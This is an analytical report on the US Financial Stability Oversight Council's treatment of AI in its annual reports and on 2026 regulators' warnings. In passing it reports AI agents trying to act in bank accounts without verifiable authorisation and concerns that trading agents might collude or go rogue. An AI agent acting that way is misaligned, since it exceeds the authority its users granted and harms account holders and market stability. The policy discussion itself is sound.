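### What was new in 2024

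Neither the executive summary nor the AI section of the Council's 2023 report warns about AI and herding, although some press reports have credited the report with such a warning. Neither part mentions the danger that many firms might depend on the same vendor. According to the summary, AI's reliance on large datasets and outside vendors creates operational risks to data controls, privacy and cybersecurity.

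The 2023 report's section on third-party providers discusses concentration in cloud services and calls reliance on cloud companies a potential risk to financial stability. In 2024, the Council extended this concern to AI vendors and added herding. Yellen had already raised both subjects in her June 2024 keynote.

### Trading agents and faster bank runs

Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr discussed these dangers in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026). He warned that traders using a small group of models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated inputs could disrupt markets more broadly, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). The Council's reasoning in 2024 was similar. Barr also said that generative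 AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, so his warning was mostly about the future.

Traders also seem to think that AI agents won't replace them soon. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that they gave two reasons, the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders know the business well, but they also have an obvious interest in believing that their jobs are safe for now.

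According to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), 87 percent of the contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's latest stability report cited AI as a salient risk, a figure published three days before the speech. Reuters lists worries about cyberattacks, complex financing of AI companies, and a slowdown in AI earnings that drags down the stock market. The last two concern investment in AI, which could go wrong even if no bank used the technology, so the figure is weak evidence about herding.

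Barr raised a risk that the Council's 2024 AI section does not mention. Customers' AI agents might move deposits automatically when they detect a better interest rate or signs of strain at a bank, leaving the bank and its regulators less time to respond. Runs had already become much faster without such agents. According to FSOC's 2023 report, Continental Illinois lost 30 percent of its deposits before it failed in 1984, and Washington Mutual lost 10 percent in 2008, each over a week or more. In 2023, First Republic lost nearly 60 percent in five to seven business days.

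Deposit insurance, through which the government covers up to $250,000, should discourage agents from moving deposits over safety concerns, but not from moving them to get a better rate. Banks also have to work out whose agents they are dealing with. Barr said major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorisation.

Bank of England officials gave similar warnings in 2026. Governor Andrew Bailey wrote that advanced AI could change the speed and scale of cyber risk and undermine confidence across markets, especially because outside providers are "highly concentrated" (Euronews, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that AI trading agents might collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading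 agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

In her speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that the next technological surprise must not become a test of financial stability. She called for more advanced stress tests and for regulators to consider circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or interrupt AI agents, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *BoE*. Such a switch could stop a wave of automated selling, but if agents also did much of the buying, halting them all at once might leave the remaining sellers without buyers.

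## What did the Council recommend, and what came of it?

In 2024 the Council recommended that member agencies continue to monitor AI and update their policies as risks emerged. It proposed no new rules for AI and did not ask firms for new data. A year later, under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the Council kept the monitoring but also gave the agencies the task of helping financial firms and regulators use more AI.

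### The recommendations of 2023, 2024 and 2025

Two of the bodies in this table coordinate the security and resilience of the US financial sector. The Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee (FBIIC) brings together government agencies, and the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC) represents the industry.

| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Keep oversight level with emerging risks or ahead of them | Update policies to address emerging risks | Watch for risks from AI inside and outside finance, and look for ways AI can make the system more resilient |
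| Expertise | Firms and regulators should both build it | Agencies should build it together, to analyse systemic risk | Agencies should find valuable uses of AI to adopt themselves |
| Existing rules | They may already apply to AI | Not mentioned | Look for rules that impede responsible adoption |
| Cooperation at home | No body named | Treasury, FBIIC and FSSCC | Treasury, FBIIC and FSSCC |
| Cooperation abroad | The G7's group of cyber experts | Foreign counterparts, on risks and benefits | Foreign counterparts, on risks and benefits |

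In 2023 FSOC asked both financial firms and regulators to build the expertise to follow AI and spot emerging risks. The 2024 recommendation covers only expertise shared among agencies. Leaving out firms is odd because the Council warned in the same report that community banks and credit unions may not understand the methods their AI vendors use.

The Council also dropped its reminder that existing requirements, such as general risk management and fair-lending rules, may apply to AI. This didn't change anyone's legal duties, but the reminder had given firms a reason to check their systems without waiting for special AI rules. That was probably useful to small lenders with few lawyers.

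The 2024 report is better in one respect, its focus on systemic risk. Agencies need to work together to find out how many lenders use the same model.

None of the AI recommendations from the three years sets a deadline or names anything an agency must produce. An agency could follow most of them by holding meetings, so outsiders can hardly tell whether it has done enough.

### What legal force do they have?

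Dodd-Frank requires the Council to make recommendations in its annual report but does not require anyone to follow them. Section 120 of the Act, however, allows the Council to recommend that a regulator apply new or stricter standards to a risky financial activity, and the regulator must then do so or explain in writing within 90 days why it will not. The Council did not invoke this section for AI. It also could not easily place an AI developer under Federal Reserve supervision, because it can designate only companies that mainly carry out financial activities.

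The annual report therefore relies on persuasion. All ten voting members signed a statement in the 2024 report that its recommendations "should be fully addressed", so the agency heads were endorsing advice to themselves. Their successors had made no such commitment. Only Jerome Powell, of the ten, also signed FSOC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). None of the ten attended the Council's meeting on 29 September 2026, according to the attendance list in U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

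### No request for data on AI

The Council did ask for data on other subjects. In 2024 it supported "enhanced data collection" on private credit, which is lending to businesses by financial firms other than banks, because regulators had little information about it. It also supported improvements to Form PF, which advisers to hedge funds use to report to regulators. It suggested that members consider collecting data on certain short-term investment vehicles where a lack of data prevented effective monitoring. The same reasoning applies to AI, since the Council had acknowledged that regulators may not know which vendors firms have in common.

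Section 4.5 of the 2024 report, on data, covers a new data collection on short-term lending, identification codes for companies, common reporting standards and a secure computing system for researchers. It makes no separate provision for AI.

The data collection on repos, which are short-term loans secured by assets such as government bonds, shows what such a request can achieve. Regulators had lacked good data on repos that do not go through a clearing house. In May 2024 the Treasury's Office of Financial Research required large brokers and dealers to report them daily, and reporting began that December. The following year, FSOC wrote that the new data suggested these repos were the largest segment, "by a sizeable margin", of a market of nearly $12 trillion.

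A similar request for AI could be short. Each large bank might list its most important uses of AI, the vendor and base model behind each, and how long it would take to replace them. Regulators could then estimate whether American lenders rely on closer to 100 separate models or closer to four. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority had published figures on providers' shares in Britain the month before the Council's 2024 report.

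There are reasonable objections to such a request. The financial sector has no agreed definition of AI, some banks do not know which base model their vendor uses, and the answers would soon be out of date. Small banks would also find another form burdensome. Limiting the request to the largest firms and their most important systems would avoid some of these problems, and learning that a bank cannot name its base model would be useful.

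Some work on cloud computing came close to this. In June 2024 the Treasury published a shared vocabulary for cloud services, partly to help identify services that the sector critically depends on. Some FBIIC agencies were working on ways to coordinate their examinations of cloud companies. These projects may help regulators find shared data centres but were not designed to find shared AI models.

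### Powers to examine vendors

The 2024 recommendation that most directly affects AI vendors is in the report's separate section on third-party providers. Federal banking regulators already examine some of the companies that serve banks, and the Council asked them to keep coordinating those examinations. Other regulators have weaker powers, so the Council asked Congress to ensure that the Federal Housing Finance Agency, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) and other relevant agencies could examine vendors and enforce rules against them.

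Suppose 300 credit unions use the same AI product to screen payments for fraud. The NCUA can ask each credit union how it checks the product, but many may know little about how the product works. Examining the vendor once would be quicker and would probably reveal more.

In 2024, FSOC noted that it had made this request every year since 2015 and that the risks had "only grown". In 2025, it repeated the request only for the housing regulator. According to an endnote, the NCUA had determined that it "may have sufficient authority" to monitor vendors through information-sharing agreements.

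Such agreements can work well when a vendor also serves banks, because the NCUA can learn what bank examiners found. They are less useful when a vendor serves only credit unions, since there may be no other regulator's findings to share. They also do not give the NCUA power to make a vendor fix a problem. The word "may" suggests that the agency was not certain. Elsewhere in the 2025 report, the Council still wrote that supervisors should have the tools they need to oversee vendor risks.

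The Council's latest annual report therefore asks Congress to act only for the housing regulator. The Treasury's account of the September 2026 meeting does not mention the subject.

The European Union has gone much further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. The law requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. It also lets European authorities designate suppliers as critical and oversee them directly, including through inspections. FSOC expected the law to affect many large American companies operating in Europe. But the law deals mainly with outages and cyberattacks. A register would help reveal that many lenders depend on one AI vendor, but it would not show whether the vendor's model misjudges borrowers.

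### A new purpose in December 2025

The Council approved its next annual report on 11 December 2025. It gave the AI section a new title, "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Promote Financial Stability". AI had been one of 14 areas of vulnerability in the 2024 report. In the new one it was one of four areas of focus, along with the Treasury market, cyber risk and bank regulation, and the Council made policy recommendations only for these four.

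Bessent explained the new approach in a letter at the front of FSOC's report. He argued that watching for vulnerabilities is important but not enough, because financial stability also depends on economic growth and economic security. When incomes rise, debts shrink relative to earnings and more borrowers repay their loans. Regulations that slow growth can therefore undermine stability, even if each one makes some firm or market safer. The Council similarly wrote that AI could raise productivity and help financial firms manage risk.

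The letter announced a new AI working group to explore how AI could make the financial system more resilient, monitor the risks of its adoption, and find uses that would make the agencies' supervision more efficient. The group would also give officials and companies a forum to identify "regulatory impediments" to responsible adoption. The 2024 AI working group had concentrated on risks, and the 2025 report's AI section includes none of that group's findings.

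The Council now wrote much more about AI's benefits, citing estimates that generative AI raises individual workers' productivity by 12 to 56 percent. It described lenders using cash-flow records to assess people with little credit history, and a member agency using machine learning to find errors in firms' regulatory reports. It also discussed agentic AI.

The discussion of risk shrank to little more than a paragraph. The AI section does not mention herding, the concentration of AI vendors, explainability or bias. It does note that smaller firms that depend on outside AI face risks because they do not fully control the tools.

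The section on cyber risk kept some of the 2024 analysis. The Council wrote there that an incident at a major provider could affect many firms, particularly if they could not easily replace the service, and that attackers could poison the data used to develop AI. But the Council no longer mentioned the less obvious danger that a shared system might appear to work normally while leading many firms to make the same bad decision.

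The Council also added a risk that the 2024 AI section had not included. It said financial firms should manage their exposure to AI-related companies, whose valuations reflected strong expectations of future earnings. A bank that lends $500 million to a builder of data centres could lose money if demand for AI is weaker than expected, even if the bank uses no AI. Other lenders and shareholders could take losses at the same time.

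This addition looked well judged in 2026. According to PYMNTS's *US Treasury Report Warns AI Bubble Could Trigger Economic Shockwaves* (2026), a draft Treasury report warned of extensive risks to the economy if the AI market repeated the dotcom bubble. But the addition does not replace the missing analysis of how financial firms use AI.

### The working group and the Council in 2026

The 2025 AI working group's main visible activity has been a series of meetings. *美金融穩定監督委員會聚焦AI與地緣政治風險 列2026年監管重點* (方, 2026) reports that Treasury staff updated the Council at its July 2026 meeting on the group and on the "AI Innovation Series", four roundtables with public and private participants. The roundtables covered AI in financial services, risk management and the technology that firms and regulators use for compliance. Council members also reviewed a quarterly update that covered AI's effects on jobs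 and capital markets.

The roundtables fit the group's instruction to hold a public-private dialogue, but the source mentions no published findings and no specific regulation that the group wanted to change.

According to the U.S. Treasury announcement, members at the September meeting heard about financial conditions, household finances, fraud and reforms to bank supervision. Technological innovation came up in the quarterly review, but the announcement lists no update from the AI working group. The group may still have been working, since it had reported only two months earlier. The meeting was closed, so the public has little more than a short official summary to go on.

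Members also approved a budget of $9,337,069 for fiscal year 2027, which pays for the Council's office at the Treasury and the office of its independent insurance expert. The announcement doesn't give staff numbers, an amount for AI or a comparison with earlier years, so it doesn't show whether the Council's resources were growing or shrinking. The budget also understates the effort available for AI, because the working groups draw on staff paid by the member agencies.

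FSOC reported in 2025 that the Treasury was working with FBIIC, FSSCC and financial firms in a new AI Executive Oversight Group. The group covered AI's role in the financial sector's cyber resilience and the obstacles to adopting AI. It follows fairly directly from the 2024 recommendation on cooperation with industry, but with more attention to adoption.

Abroad, much of the work goes through the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies. In August 2026, its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) that markets were vulnerable to a disorderly fall, and he also cautioned about frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. He set out the Board's work on AI that October, according to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026). The Board's 12 sound practices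 for AI have the same weakness as the Council's recommendations, because the Board cannot make binding rules and relies on national regulators to act.

The Council does not appear to have published a 2026 annual report by 5 December. It approved the previous three between 6 and 14 December, so this one would not yet be late.

### Is monitoring enough?

Critics can argue that the Council identified a danger to the whole financial system and then mostly monitored it. After three annual reports, it has published no estimate of how many American firms depend on the same AI models. State attorneys general and the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wanted stronger action. Williams (2026) reported in *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* that members of both parties were also worried about AI when Bessent testified to a House committee in September 2026.

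Writing rules is up to the member agencies, some of which have issued guidance. The lack of data on shared models is harder to excuse, because only the Council has the specific job of looking across all the agencies.

Officials who favour faster adoption point out that caution has drawbacks too. The Treasury credited improved fraud detection, including machine learning, with preventing or recovering more than $4 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2024. Banks that are slow to adopt AI may also struggle to defend themselves against criminals who use it. And FSOC argued in 2025 that complex banking rules had pushed lending towards companies outside the banking system. Strict AI rules for banks alone might likewise push AI-based lending towards firms that supervisors know less about.

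This argument would be stronger if the Council had identified a financial regulation that had blocked a useful AI system. The AI section of the 2025 report names none and leaves the working group to look for examples. The productivity estimates are for individual workers, so they provide little evidence about whether AI makes the financial system more stable.

Bessent himself seems to have become more worried about AI. By June 2026, his concern came partly from threats to the systems that carry payments between banks, according to Mueller (2026) in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*. Banks feared that advanced models could make an outage more likely and leave them unable to send money.

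The two sides disagree about how strict the rules should be, but both need to know which firms rely on which systems. Collecting that information would not stop a bank from using AI, and it could help regulators decide where faster adoption is safe.
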